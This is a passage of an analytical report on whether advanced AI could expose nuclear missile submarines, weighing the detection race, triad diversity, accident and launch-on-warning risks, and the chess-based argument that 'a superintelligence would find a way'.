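Stefanick argues that new sensors, underwater drones and better data processing will protect missile submarines more easily than they will threaten them, mainly because of distance. A defender can connect seabed sensors to shore by cable, recharge drones at nearby docks and cover the area with aircraft, while a hunter must work far from home without being noticed.

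The mathematics of searching shows how much this matters. If a hunter needs a time *T* to sweep an area once, the chance of finding a submarine that moves about at random is

1 − exp(−*t*/*T*)

after a time *t*. The submarine can wander into places the hunter has already searched, so the chance never reaches 100%. It takes about 3*T* to reach 95% and 5.3*T* to reach 99.5%, the level that an attack on ten submarines would require for each one.

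All that time, the defender is searching for the hunter. Suppose *T* is 30 days, so that the hunter needs about 160 days to reach 99.5%. If the defender's sensors take 30 days on average to detect the hunter, the hunter has about a 0.5% chance of staying unnoticed that long. If they take ten times as long, the chance is still only 59%. The chance that the defender detects the hunter first is the defender's detection rate divided by the sum of the two sides' rates, so adding sensors improves the defender's odds.

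After finding its target, a hunter has to follow it. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the follower has to manoeuvre to work out where the target is. Stefanick thinks following is unreliable unless the follower is both quieter and faster than its target. American submarines once had both advantages over Soviet ones, but he doubts they will regain them over Russian or Chinese boats. A missile submarine can also lead a follower past its own side's sensors, which Cold War analysts called "delousing".

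The defender can use active sonar freely in its home waters, where a hunter would reveal itself by doing so. The defender can also place silent receivers away from the transmitter, so the hunter doesn't know where the receivers are. In 2017, China announced a plan to spend about $300 million over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises a drone called Surrogat, with a range of 1,400 kilometres, that can imitate a submarine and lay a false trail.

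These advantages hold against hunters that have to enter the defended sea, but retreating to home waters could be a mistake against a detection system in orbit. The Barents Sea covers about 1.4 million square kilometres, roughly a 37th of the 20 million square miles (52 million square kilometres) in the earlier examples, so a satellite search confined to it would produce about a 37th as many false alarms. The Yellow Sea, at most 140 metres deep, is too shallow for a submarine to dive out of a laser's reach, though clouds and murky water may still hide it.

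A navy therefore needs to know which signature gave its submarines away, not merely that someone has been following them. The second delay doesn't really begin until the navy knows this.

Retreat would also be a bigger change for the United States, which sends its SSBNs out alone across two oceans and would have to assign ships and aircraft to guard them, as Russia and China do.

### Whether the better AI wins the race

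Stefanick's forecast covers the next 20 years and assumes that the United States and its allies improve their sensors in parallel with China and Russia. Pimpale disputes this assumption, arguing that AI could put one side many years ahead. That side could then respond to each countermeasure with a new sensor before the other side had another countermeasure ready.

The formula for the opening limits this argument, because if the hider learns of the method by the time it enters service, *L* is no greater than *F* and the opening cannot last longer than *H*. Even an extremely fast finder then gets at most six years against a hider that needs six years to reply, and at most a month against one that can reply in a month by changing how its submarines patrol. The opening can last longer than *H* only if the method stays secret after it enters service, which is why a hidden improvement in data processing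 is so worrying.

Speed matters more over several rounds. Suppose the hider learns of each method when it enters service, and the finder starts on the next one as soon as the hider has replied. The hidden force is then vulnerable for a fraction

*H* / (*F* + *H*)

of the time. With three years to build each system and six to answer it, that is 67%. If each answer takes only a month, it falls to about 3%. If the finder also works ten times faster, it rises again to about 22%, which would be very uncomfortable for a state that relies on submarines. However, this assumes that the finder never runs out of new methods, and most of a submarine's signals face physical limits that no amount of research can remove.

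AI could also speed up both sides. If every delay became ten times shorter, a five-year opening would last six months. But the delays probably won't shrink equally, because software is much easier to speed up than shipbuilding. Pimpale's estimates already reflect this.

Generous and colleagues worry about how slowly nuclear forces can adapt. Besides the long service life of the Columbia class, they cite warheads, where even modest changes typically take a decade. They also doubt that anyone can modify today's weapons to protect them against every weakness AI might find. This is a good argument against relying on a fixed design, and it applies most strongly to signatures that come from the hull. It is weaker for signatures that depend on speed, depth or place, because a captain can change those even in a decades-old boat.

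### Deception and its limits

AI can also help a military mislead anyone searching for its nuclear forces. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI may increase uncertainty in war rather than reduce it. Techniques that help one military interpret sensor data can help another produce convincing false data.

False contacts are a promising way to counter underwater tracking. A tracking program joins separate contacts into a path, and it can join false contacts into paths that look just as plausible. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that such a program can lose its targets once false alarms become dense enough, even with unlimited computing power. The threshold differs from system to system, but where it applies, even a superintelligence would need better data to overcome it.

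Decoys could push a searcher towards that threshold. A navy can record one of its own missile submarines and play the sound from a drone. Shallow water makes the copy more convincing at a distance because it weakens some frequencies more than others and removes details that would distinguish the copy from the original. Better magnetometers may also be easier to fool, according to Stefanick, because a decoy has to reproduce only a faint field at long range. A fairly weak light at the surface could imitate or drown out a laser satellite's echo. Imaging radar is harder to deceive because the jammer needs to know the satellite's position very precisely.

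But a decoy has to imitate whatever the finder measures. A small drone playing a recording does not disturb the water the way a 20,000-tonne submarine does, and it emits no neutrinos, so combining several sensors would expose many decoys. A signature the hider has not discovered would be an even bigger problem for the hider, because the decoys would not be designed to imitate it. Geist's argument is therefore strong for better versions of known sensors, but much weaker for an unforeseen effect that the finder has kept secret.

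### What would decide the race

How quickly submarines could respond depends mostly on whether the new signature fades when they slow down, dive or move elsewhere. Sound and surface waves fade in this way, and laser echoes fade with depth. If an unforeseen signature behaved the same way, submarines already at sea could respond within days of learning about it, and Pimpale's faster finder would gain little. A signature that persisted at low speed and great depth would be harder to counter. A moving submarine always disturbs the water, because a 170-metre hull has to push water aside to move, but nobody has shown that a searcher could detect that disturbance across a whole ocean.

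The speed of the response also depends on how soon the hider learns that its forces can be detected. American submarines followed Soviet ones for years before the Soviet navy understood how often it was happening. A navy can shorten this delay by looking for new signatures on its own boats, and AI helps the hider as much as the finder. If both have similar AI systems, the hider may well find the weakness first, because it can run experiments on its own boats.

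If the hider needs new equipment to respond, the outcome depends on how far ahead the other side is in AI. With a lead of a few months, the follower could probably copy the method and start work on a countermeasure before the leader had built enough sensors. With a lead of many years, the leader might field two or three systems while the follower was still refitting its fleet to counter the first. Russia would be in a weaker position than China because it has little AI industry of its own.

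Before anyone discovers a new detection method, a navy can measure how long some of its responses would take. It can order submarines to change depth, speed or patrol area at short notice, and use its own sensors to record how much each known signature falls. It can also keep spare dock space and leave room on new submarines for extra coils, coatings and decoys. The Columbia class will have to adapt in these ways several times if science speeds up as much as the Los Alamos authors expect.

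## Varied nuclear forces as insurance against a detection breakthrough

If a state cannot counter a new detection method in time, it can still rely on weapons that the method does not find. The United States, Russia and China each keep a triad, meaning nuclear weapons on submarines, land-based missiles and aircraft. Each leg of the triad is vulnerable in its own way. Submarines are safe until an enemy finds them, destroying hundreds of silos takes a great many accurate warheads, and bombers are in most danger on the ground. A discovery about submarine wakes would therefore not help an enemy destroy silos or airfields.

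### Official reasoning since 1983

The American triad did not begin as insurance. The Congressional Research Service (1981), which briefs the US Congress, thought that a retaliatory force should "forestall technological surprise". But it also thought that the politics of the armed services had shaped the triad, and that strategic requirements had not dominated the decisions.

The best-known official argument for keeping the nuclear triad is the *Report of the President's Commission on Strategic Forces* (1983). Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, chaired the panel, usually called the Scowcroft Commission. Its members saw each leg as a hedge in case the Soviet Union found a way to defeat the others. They thought it unwise to rely so heavily on submarines that nothing could offset a breakthrough in anti-submarine warfare. They did not expect such a breakthrough, because they thought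 searching the open ocean would remain very difficult for a long time, but they wanted insurance against one.

The commission gave two further reasons for variety. If the Soviet Union had only one or two legs to defeat, it could concentrate its research on them. An attack also could not easily surprise the bombers and the silos at once, because missiles from nearby submarines would arrive sooner than missiles from the Soviet Union. Bombers and silos were therefore "more survivable together" than either would be alone.

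AI weakens the argument about research. If testing ideas becomes as easy as the Los Alamos paper predicts, a rival can look for weaknesses in all three legs at once, though it would still have to divide its ships, satellites and sea trials among them. AI barely affects the argument about timing, because better science does little to change how long a missile takes to arrive.

The Scowcroft Commission also disliked putting about 200 warheads on each of a few large submarines. It recommended research on smaller ones that would present an attacker with "radically different problems". The United States has followed this advice only in part. Each Columbia-class boat will have 16 missile tubes, compared with the 20 missiles on each current boat, but there will be 12 boats instead of 14. More boats would help against an imperfect search. If a searcher has an independent 95% chance of finding each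 boat, the chance of finding all of them falls from 60% with ten boats to 36% with twenty. Extra boats of the same design would help much less if the searcher could detect a signature they all share.

Later administrations kept the argument but changed its emphasis, as quotations in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) show. In its 2010 review of nuclear policy, the Obama administration referred to "hedging against potential technical problems or vulnerabilities". The Trump administration stressed the legs' overlapping strengths in its 2018 review, and the Biden administration listed qualities such as responsiveness, flexibility and visibility in its 2022 review.

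The 2022 review is still the latest of its kind. *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon decided against a full successor and began a narrower "nuclear strategy review", which will consider whether American forces are large enough to deter Russia and China together. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024), an American think tank, reprinted parts of the 1983 report and called it "surprisingly contemporary".

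### What each state would have left

The table imagines that rivals could find and strike a state's submarines, and uses Kristensen and Korda's estimates for what would remain.

| State | Remaining ways to deliver nuclear weapons | Main weakness of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | Not applicable |
| France | 50 fighters | They need warning to leave their airfields |
| United States | 400 missiles in silos, 60 bombers | Silos and bomber bases have known positions |
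| Russia | 198 mobile launchers and 126 silos for intercontinental missiles, 60 bombers | Launchers depend on cover and gaps in satellite coverage |
| China | 132 mobile launchers and about 340 silos for intercontinental missiles, 20 bombers | As for Russia, and some silos may be empty |

Britain is the most exposed, because an attacker would normally have to find only one boat at sea. An October 2025 opinion piece in Armed Forces Press argues that better detection would rule out a submarine-only force. That goes too far for Britain, because an attacker would also have to fear its American ally. But the same breakthrough might expose American submarines too, which would make the American guarantee less reassuring.

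DW puts France's arsenal at 290 warheads, for use on submarines or Rafale fighters. The fighters give France a second way to retaliate, but there are few of them, and they have to take off and then get through an enemy's air defences.

Submarines are the only leg of its nuclear triad that the United States hides at sea or on land. In September 2022 they carried 981 (69%) of the 1,420 deployed US warheads counted under the New START treaty with Russia. This somewhat overstates their share, because the treaty counted one warhead per bomber and a bomber can carry up to 20. American, British and French submarines are quiet, so these three states probably face a lower chance of exposure than states with noisier submarines, but they would lose more if their submarines were found.

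The Scowcroft Commission wanted a small, single-warhead missile that could travel on mobile launchers. The United States developed one, nicknamed Midgetman, and cancelled it in 1992. Armed Forces Press suggests deploying mobile missiles if submarines become easier to find. That would add a second hidden force, but the public might object as strongly as it did before, and radar satellites now make launchers harder to hide.

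China currently has less to lose from a breakthrough in detecting submarines. Erickson (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, expects the future Type 096 submarine to be China's first truly survivable one, so China would become more exposed to such a breakthrough as its fleet improved. For now, a breakthrough in detecting mobile launchers would hurt Russia and China much more, and would not affect the United States.

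### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose each of three legs has a 5% chance of being exposed over some period. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three is

0.05³ = 0.000125,

or one in 8,000. Now suppose that a fraction *s* of each leg's risk comes from a single cause that would expose all three together. If *p* is the total risk to each leg, the chance of losing all three is about

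*sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)³.

When four-fifths of the risk is shared, the first term is 4% and the second is one in a million, so the chance of losing everything is about 4%. That is 320 times what it would be if the risks were independent.

| Share of each leg's risk from a common cause | One leg | Two legs | Three legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.25% | 0.0125% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| 20% | 5% | 1.2% | 1% |
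| 80% | 5% | 4% | 4% |

Even if only a hundredth of each leg's risk is shared, that shared risk accounts for about four-fifths of the chance of losing all three. If 20% is shared, a third leg adds very little protection beyond the second. A government that wants better insurance should therefore look for weaknesses its legs share before it adds another.

### Whether one superintelligence is a shared cause

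A rival's superintelligence could look for weaknesses in every leg of a nuclear force at the same time. But success against one leg might not mean success against the others, because different physical facts determine whether each search can work.

To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival gains a superintelligence well ahead of everyone else. If it does, it has a 50% chance of exposing each leg, and success against one leg makes success against another no more likely. Each leg still faces a 5% risk, but the chance of losing all three is

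0.10 × 0.5³ = 1.25%.

This is 100 times the figure for independent risks but less than a third of the 4% figure. By this calculation, the chance of losing all three legs would reach 4% only if the superintelligence had about a 90% chance of succeeding against each one. If it had only a 20% chance against each, and the risk per leg stayed at 5%, the chance of losing all three would be 0.2%. Treating superintelligence as an almost completely shared cause therefore means assuming that it would succeed at nearly anything, which is close to the "godlike" AI that Goldstein and Salib warn against imagining.

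Much of the risk to submarines and mobile launchers is separate because they hide in different ways. Silos are not hidden, so a new sensor would not reduce the number of warheads needed to destroy them. Small drones threaten parked bombers but not submerged submarines. Liang reports that the head of US Strategic Command expressed concern about the weaknesses Ukraine exposed when its drones struck Russian strategic forces in June 2025. In March 2026, unidentified drones flew over an American bomber base in Louisiana for about a week.

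Other risks threaten more than one leg of the triad. Radar satellites can look for both launchers and shallow submarine wakes. An AI system that combined intercepted messages with activity at bases might locate several kinds of weapon. Every leg also needs an order to fire, so a rival that disabled the command network could prevent retaliation without finding any weapons. The Scowcroft Commission made protecting that network the first defence priority. A triad is good insurance against the discovery of a new effect in seawater that reveals submarines, weaker insurance against much better inference from combined data, and poor insurance against an attack on the command network.

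### The Los Alamos proposal for more variety

Generous and colleagues think a triad of today's weapons may not be varied enough. Because changing existing systems is slow and might not remove the weaknesses AI finds, they consider it "a safer bet" to prepare a wide range of ways to retaliate. They write that the United States has developed many options it chose not to deploy, which would not fail for the same reasons as its present forces, and that AI could help find more. With constant innovation, they believe, the country could probably always threaten an attacker with unacceptable consequences.

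This follows the logic of the calculation above, since an option is most valuable if it would survive anything that defeats the others. But Generous and colleagues do not name the options, so it is hard to judge how much their weaknesses overlap. An option that is only a design is also no use in a crisis unless the country can build it in time.

Deterrence depends on what a rival's leaders believe, as the Scowcroft Commission emphasised, so a completely secret weapon deters nobody. But once a government describes a weapon, its rivals can start looking for a way to defeat it. A government could announce that it has several unusual options without explaining them, but its rivals might then assume the worst and build more weapons. Generous and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could provoke a destabilising arms race.

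The Pentagon is also looking for more nuclear options, but mostly for new ways to use the weapons rather than new ways for them to survive an attack. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) describes a review meant to give the White House more choices. Liang reports that the official responsible for nuclear deterrence said in March that work on additional regional options would focus on existing warheads and platforms. The low-yield warhead that the US Navy received in 2020, for example, sits on the same submarines as the larger warheads and would be lost if those submarines were destroyed.

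These options have critics too. Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley urged the defence secretary in November to drop the plans, arguing that leaders may see lower-yield weapons as more "usable", which would make nuclear war more likely (Wilkins, 2026, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons*). The same objection could apply to some of the unusual weapons that the Los Alamos proposal would add.

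### What variety costs

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that operating and modernising American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years. For the 2026 budget year, the Pentagon planned about $11.5 billion for Columbia-class submarines, $10.3 billion for the B-21 bomber, which will also have non-nuclear missions, and $4.2 billion for Sentinel, the next silo-based missile. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $71 billion for the triad, according to The Watch's *U.S. announces plans to upgrade nuclear triad* (2026). Sentinel is the least expensive of the three new systems in the 2026 budget plans, and its weaknesses differ greatly from a submarine's, but it has already had serious cost overruns and delays.

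Money spent on a third leg can't be spent on finding weaknesses in the other two. The Scowcroft Commission wanted to do both, and called the programme to avoid surprise in anti-submarine warfare vitally important. Searching a country's own submarines for new detectable signatures would probably cost far less than a new class of missile.

Every leg also adds its own risk of accidents. In 1966 an American bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Spain, and four hydrogen bombs fell. In 1980 a dropped tool led to an explosion that threw a warhead out of a silo in Arkansas. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion. But while adding legs reduces the chance that all of them fail at once, it increases the chance of an accident, because accident risks add up instead of multiplying together. If each leg had a one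 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, one leg would have about a 3% chance of at least one in 30 years, and three legs would have about 9%.

A new leg can also change how a state handles its warheads. India has long been thought to store its warheads apart from its launchers in peacetime, according to a report in The News, a Pakistani newspaper, on the Stockholm institute's estimates. A submarine on a deterrent patrol has to carry its warheads, so India gives up some of the protection of separate storage when it sends one to sea.

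The most dangerous drawback of silos is the pressure they create to launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. Kristensen and Korda estimate that states keep 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on ballistic missiles at high alert. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Gebara (2026) describes China as moving towards launch on warning as its arsenal grows.

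Warnings of a missile attack can be wrong. In September 1983, five months after the Scowcroft Commission reported, sunlight on clouds caused Soviet satellites to signal an American missile launch, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The commission had distinguished launching on warning from launching after nuclear explosions on American soil, when a false alarm would no longer be possible.

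A government that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can wait out a doubtful warning. If a discovery exposed the submarines, the missiles in silos would still deter an attack, but the president would have to decide very quickly whether to launch them. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and confirming the attack and carrying out a launch order would leave the president perhaps ten minutes or less to decide.

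## How much weight "a superintelligence would find a way" deserves

When asked how a superintelligence would find hidden submarines, people who make the unknown-unknowns argument often answer with an analogy to chess. A beginner can't predict how a world champion will win, but can be almost certain that the champion will. This reasoning works for chess, and how well it applies to hidden nuclear forces depends on how similar the two cases are.

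### Predicting the result without the moves

When the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to sell a story about a human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, a LessWrong article, generalizes the point. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict all its moves, but they knew it would try to win and had reason to think it would succeed.

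Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes the point more precise in *Expected Creative Surprises*. Suppose he assigns a probability to each move Kasparov might make, and a computer picks its moves at random with those probabilities. His forecast is the same for both players on every turn, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. A strange move by the computer is probably a blunder, while Kasparov probably made his because he saw something Yudkowsky missed. A belief about a player's skill therefore contains information that a list of likely moves doesn't.

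If the same holds for submarine detection, a list of methods that don't work is weak evidence that submarines are safe, because a superintelligence would use a method not on the list.

*Belief in Intelligence*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, describes a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but confidently expects to arrive. This confidence depends on the friend wanting to get there, driving competently and knowing the city. It also depends on there being a road to the airport, which the essay takes for granted. If a flood had cut every road, a better driver would not help.

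The chess inference depends on similar conditions. A winning position must be reachable, the player must know the rules, and a record of wins must show that the player is as strong as we think.

### Whether the position is winnable

No player, however intelligent, can beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses. Chess is much richer, but even there a superhuman player loses if its handicap is large enough. The blogger titotal tested this in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* by playing Stockfish 14, an engine rated about 3,550. Titotal, rated about 1,100 (a master is rated about 2,200), won about nine games in ten when Stockfish started without its queen, half when it lacked two bishops, and about one in fifty when it lacked a rook. Titotal concluded that some imbalance of resources is always too large for intelligence to overcome.

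That is true, but sceptics have tended to set the limit too low. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimated that the engine AlphaZero would play at a rating of only about 1,500 without its queen. Programmers have since built versions of another engine, Leela, for handicap games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a human now needs to be close to international master strength, about 2,400, to break even in fast games against Leela without its queen. Leela without a rook scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses in fast games against players in the world's top 50.

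In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the engine gave up its queen in exchange for a knight. Several grandmasters scored less than half the points, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best fast-chess players in the world, won, 20 points to 14.

Leela wins these games by keeping the position complicated until the human makes a mistake, and that matters more for submarines than how often it wins. Everyone who beat it at rook odds in Jerusalem played with at least 97% accuracy. People made fewer mistakes when they had more time to think, and Leela's performance rating without a rook fell from about 2,900 in fast games to about 2,300 in slow ones.

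The chess argument supports the claim much better where concealment depends on what people do than where it depends on a property of water. A superintelligence could exploit mistakes by crews, shipyards and headquarters, such as a worn pump, a launcher parked in the open or a carelessly sent message, but seawater absorbs the same share of a laser pulse however clever the laser's designer is.

### Known rules, unknown facts and a short record

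*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the rules of chess are fully known and that players are ignorant only of the consequences. Players can also see the whole board, so they can reduce their ignorance by thinking more. If Carroll is right, the laws that apply in the ocean are known well enough for this purpose, but the state of the water is not, so someone has to measure it.

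Greater intelligence cannot remove every limit on measurement. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five, so an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces, because 5⁴ is 625. Predicting the ocean's noise in order to subtract it is difficult for the same reason wherever turbulence amplifies small errors.

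Yudkowsky's own account of unpredictability, in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), allows for such limits. He observes that a novice can't predict a chess program's moves but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Similarly, nobody can predict which experiments a superintelligence would run, but we can predict that none of them would change how many neutrinos a rival's reactor emits.

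A comment on the AlphaZero essay offers a good reply to this. It suggests comparing noughts and crosses, chess and Go, each of which has more possible strategies than the last. Greater intelligence matters more in the richer games, and oceanography is richer than Go. This is a reason to take wake detection more seriously than neutrino detection, since a wake involves turbulence, chemistry and marine life.

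Leela's handicap versions had played more than a million games by December 2025, whereas the deep sound channel is the only clear case of a new effect that exposed hidden submarines. Estimates of the chance of another such effect range from a few per cent to more than half, depending on the assumptions. AI's successes are mostly in problems whose solutions a computer can check. This evidence doesn't show that a superintelligence would fail, but it gives much less reason for confidence than Leela's games do.

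### What would count against the claim

*Belief in Intelligence* calls the belief that Kasparov is the better chess player a "testable, falsifiable prediction", because he could lose. "A superintelligence would find a way" usually comes with no such test. If a navy announces a new detection method, the claim looks right, but if 20 years pass without one, its supporters can say that the AI was not intelligent enough or that the method is secret. Since the claim fits either outcome, neither is evidence for it.

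Supporters can repair this by naming a system, a deadline and a trial. For example, they could predict that within ten years of an AI surpassing the best physicists, a navy will locate one of its own quiet SSBNs in the open ocean without knowing its course. Suppose someone gives a probability *b* that a usable method exists, and thinks that we would have heard of it by the deadline with probability *q* if it did. When the deadline passes in silence, the probability should fall to

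*b*(1 − *q*) / (*b*(1 − *q*) + 1 − *b*).

If the starting probability *b* is 30% and the chance *q* that a success would have become public is 80%, the lack of public reports lowers the probability to about 8%. If half of all successes would stay secret, *q* is only 40%, and the probability falls to about 20%. Secrecy makes the lack of reports weaker evidence, but anyone who doesn't lower their estimate at all is not making a testable prediction.

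### When both sides have the better player

The inference also leads to a contradiction. If a superintelligence would find a way to detect a submarine, a superintelligence working for the other side would presumably find a way to keep it hidden, and they can't both succeed.

Chess games have tended to end in draws more often as both players have improved. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote that correct play by both sides ought to end in a draw. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75% of the games in his 1886 title match nevertheless had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines, decisive results were common before engines became strong, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. Kaan reports in *The 100 pct draw problem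 in ICCF (top) correspondence chess* that every game in a recent world championship was drawn unless someone entered a move wrongly.

For nuclear forces, a draw would suit the hider, since a submarine that stays hidden has done its job. But chess starts from a nearly equal position, and nobody has shown that the contest between hiding and finding does, so it could favour either side. To avoid detection by its reactor neutrinos, a submarine can only use less power or keep its distance, but the finder has no practical detector. The symmetry objection therefore shows only that intelligence alone can't settle whether submarines would stay safe. That also depends on the physics and on how far ahead one side is.

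The objection is weaker if only one side has a superintelligence. Supporters who rely on a large lead should say so, because their claim then depends on forecasts about both the AI race and the ocean.

### "Not impossible" and "not imagined"

Some arguments conclude that something will probably happen because no known law forbids it. *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, also by Yudkowsky, recommends asking whether a possibility is allowed or prohibited, and warns that there are few propositions about the future we are forced to accept. A superintelligence might find an unnoticed signature, but the claim that it would find one is much stronger and needs its own evidence.

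Supporters can answer that only one of many possible routes has to work, much like the Los Alamos argument about thousands of cheap attempts. But they still have to justify the probability they give each route, and the same background noise could defeat several of them.

*The Power of Intelligence* questions the related assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unbounded power. Even if an AI could think far better than humans, it might have little room to improve a particular sensor. Some magnetometers, for example, already add far less noise to a measurement than the sea does.

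Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they treat their failure to imagine a method as strong evidence that none exists. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) gives the example of a chimpanzee that feels safe from humans in a tree because it can't imagine ladders or helicopters. The chimpanzee knows that some methods fail, but it has no argument that rules out the others.

The formula above also shows how much our failure to think of a method should lower the probability that one exists. Here *q* is the chance that people would already have thought of a usable method if one existed. Starting again from 30%, the probability falls to about 4% if *q* is 90%, but only to about 26% if *q* is 20%. *q* is probably high for magnetic detection, which navies have studied for 80 years, and probably much lower for an effect that involves plankton, layered water and chemistry together.

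### What a calculation of near-impossibility is worth

A sceptic with a physical limit has a stronger argument than one who merely can't think of a method. But physicists can be wrong about limits. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for this. When a report puts the chance of an event at one in a billion, the figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

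P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of the event if it does. The total probability of the event is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Now suppose a physicist argues that a superintelligence has only a 0.1% chance of making quiet submarines findable across the ocean. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, and a 20% chance of exposure in that case. The total is

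0.001 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1%. More than nine-tenths of this comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. If the physicist refined the calculation until the 0.1% became one in a million, the total would still be 1%.

The table shows how the total changes with the two numbers that the physics doesn't supply.

| Chance that the argument is unsound | 5% chance of exposure if it is | 20% chance | 50% chance |
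|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 0.35% | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 10% |

Ord and colleagues sort the possible errors into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years using an incomplete theory, because nobody yet knew about the heat from radioactive decay. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the four to eight they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one program used imperial units and another used metric.

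These errors correspond roughly to the kinds of discovery that could expose a submarine. A new law would mean that the theory was wrong, and a new effect would mean that the model had left something out. If the chance of being adequate is 99.9% for the theory, 96% for the model and 99% for the calculation, the chance that all three are adequate is about 95%. Most of the remaining 5% is the chance that the model is inadequate, which fits the argument that an unnoticed effect is much more plausible than a new force.

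Independent arguments reduce the doubt. If two separate arguments each have a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is only 0.25%, and the 1.1% in the example falls to about 0.15%. This strengthens the case against compact neutrino detectors, because both theorems and measured reaction rates support it. It does less for the case against detecting deep wakes, because estimates by different specialists tend to rely on similar models of the sea.

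An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion. Critics feared that the RHIC particle accelerator in New York might destroy the Earth, and it ran for five years on a safety argument with a gap. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been there to observe it. When Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom repaired the gap, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. This is a reason not to set the chance of exposure too high if the physics argument fails.

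This method could be abused to give any claim a 1% chance of being true, including claims about perpetual motion. Ord and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that nobody could safely drop a pencil because no proof of safety is perfect. They answer that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause a disaster. Any estimate of the chance of exposure if the argument fails therefore needs reasons too, and for some proposals that chance is close to zero.

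Doubt about an argument should move extreme estimates towards the middle, including those of people who are nearly certain that a superintelligence would succeed. Suppose the chess argument makes someone 99% sure, but they think there is an even chance that it doesn't carry over to the ocean, in which case they would put the chance of success at 2%. Their overall estimate should be about 50%.

### A graded rule

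How much weight the claim deserves depends on what the superintelligence would have to discover. The chances below are rough judgements that assume it works with a well-equipped navy for ten years.

| What it would have to do | Example | Chance of success | Effect on quiet submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradict a tested law | Radar that passes through 100 metres of seawater | Under one in 10,000 | Decisive |
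| Escape a limit that covers every design of a certain kind | A compact detector for reactor neutrinos | About one in 1,000 | Possibly decisive |
| Find an unnoticed consequence of known laws | A lasting biological or chemical response to a wake | 2% to 10% | Anything from negligible to decisive |
| Extract more from existing recordings | A better sonar algorithm | Nearly certain | Usually modest |
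| Extend a known instrument | A larger hydrophone array, a quieter magnetometer | Nearly certain | Usually modest |

"A superintelligence would find a way" sounds plausible because of the bottom two rows and alarming because of the top three, so it helps to ask which row the speaker means. The 2% to 10% estimate is for finding a usable effect. The chance that such an effect would expose a whole fleet before the hider responded is lower.

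The bottom rows matter much more for mobile launchers, because ordinary radar already threatens these launchers. "A superintelligence would find a way" is a stronger claim for them, though people could also find a way without a superintelligence.

*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, describes a superintelligence's exact technology as hard to predict, but says it is an "easier call" that the technology would be close to the physical limits. Even a detector at the physical limit could not find a submarine by its gravity, but nobody knows where the limit is for detecting its wake.

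Some kinds of evidence should raise the estimate:

- A sensor repeatedly picks out submarines in blind trials through an effect that nobody predicted, especially in more than one ocean.
- An AI system predicts a surprising effect in turbulent water or marine life, and experimenters confirm it.
- A navy with good intelligence abruptly changes how its missile submarines patrol, or cancels their replacements without a convincing explanation.

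Others should lower it:

- A navy runs a large AI-assisted search on its own boats, in several seasons and seas, and finds nothing.
- Physicists derive a limit on the wake that holds for any mechanism, as they have for neutrinos.
- The hiding states acquire AI about as good as the finder's.

More AI proofs of mathematical theorems should add only slightly to the weight this argument deserves, since they are evidence of better reasoning but not much evidence about what traces submarines leave in the water. A magnetometer with less internal noise should hardly change that weight unless it also comes with a way to remove noise from the sea.

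### Forecasting and planning

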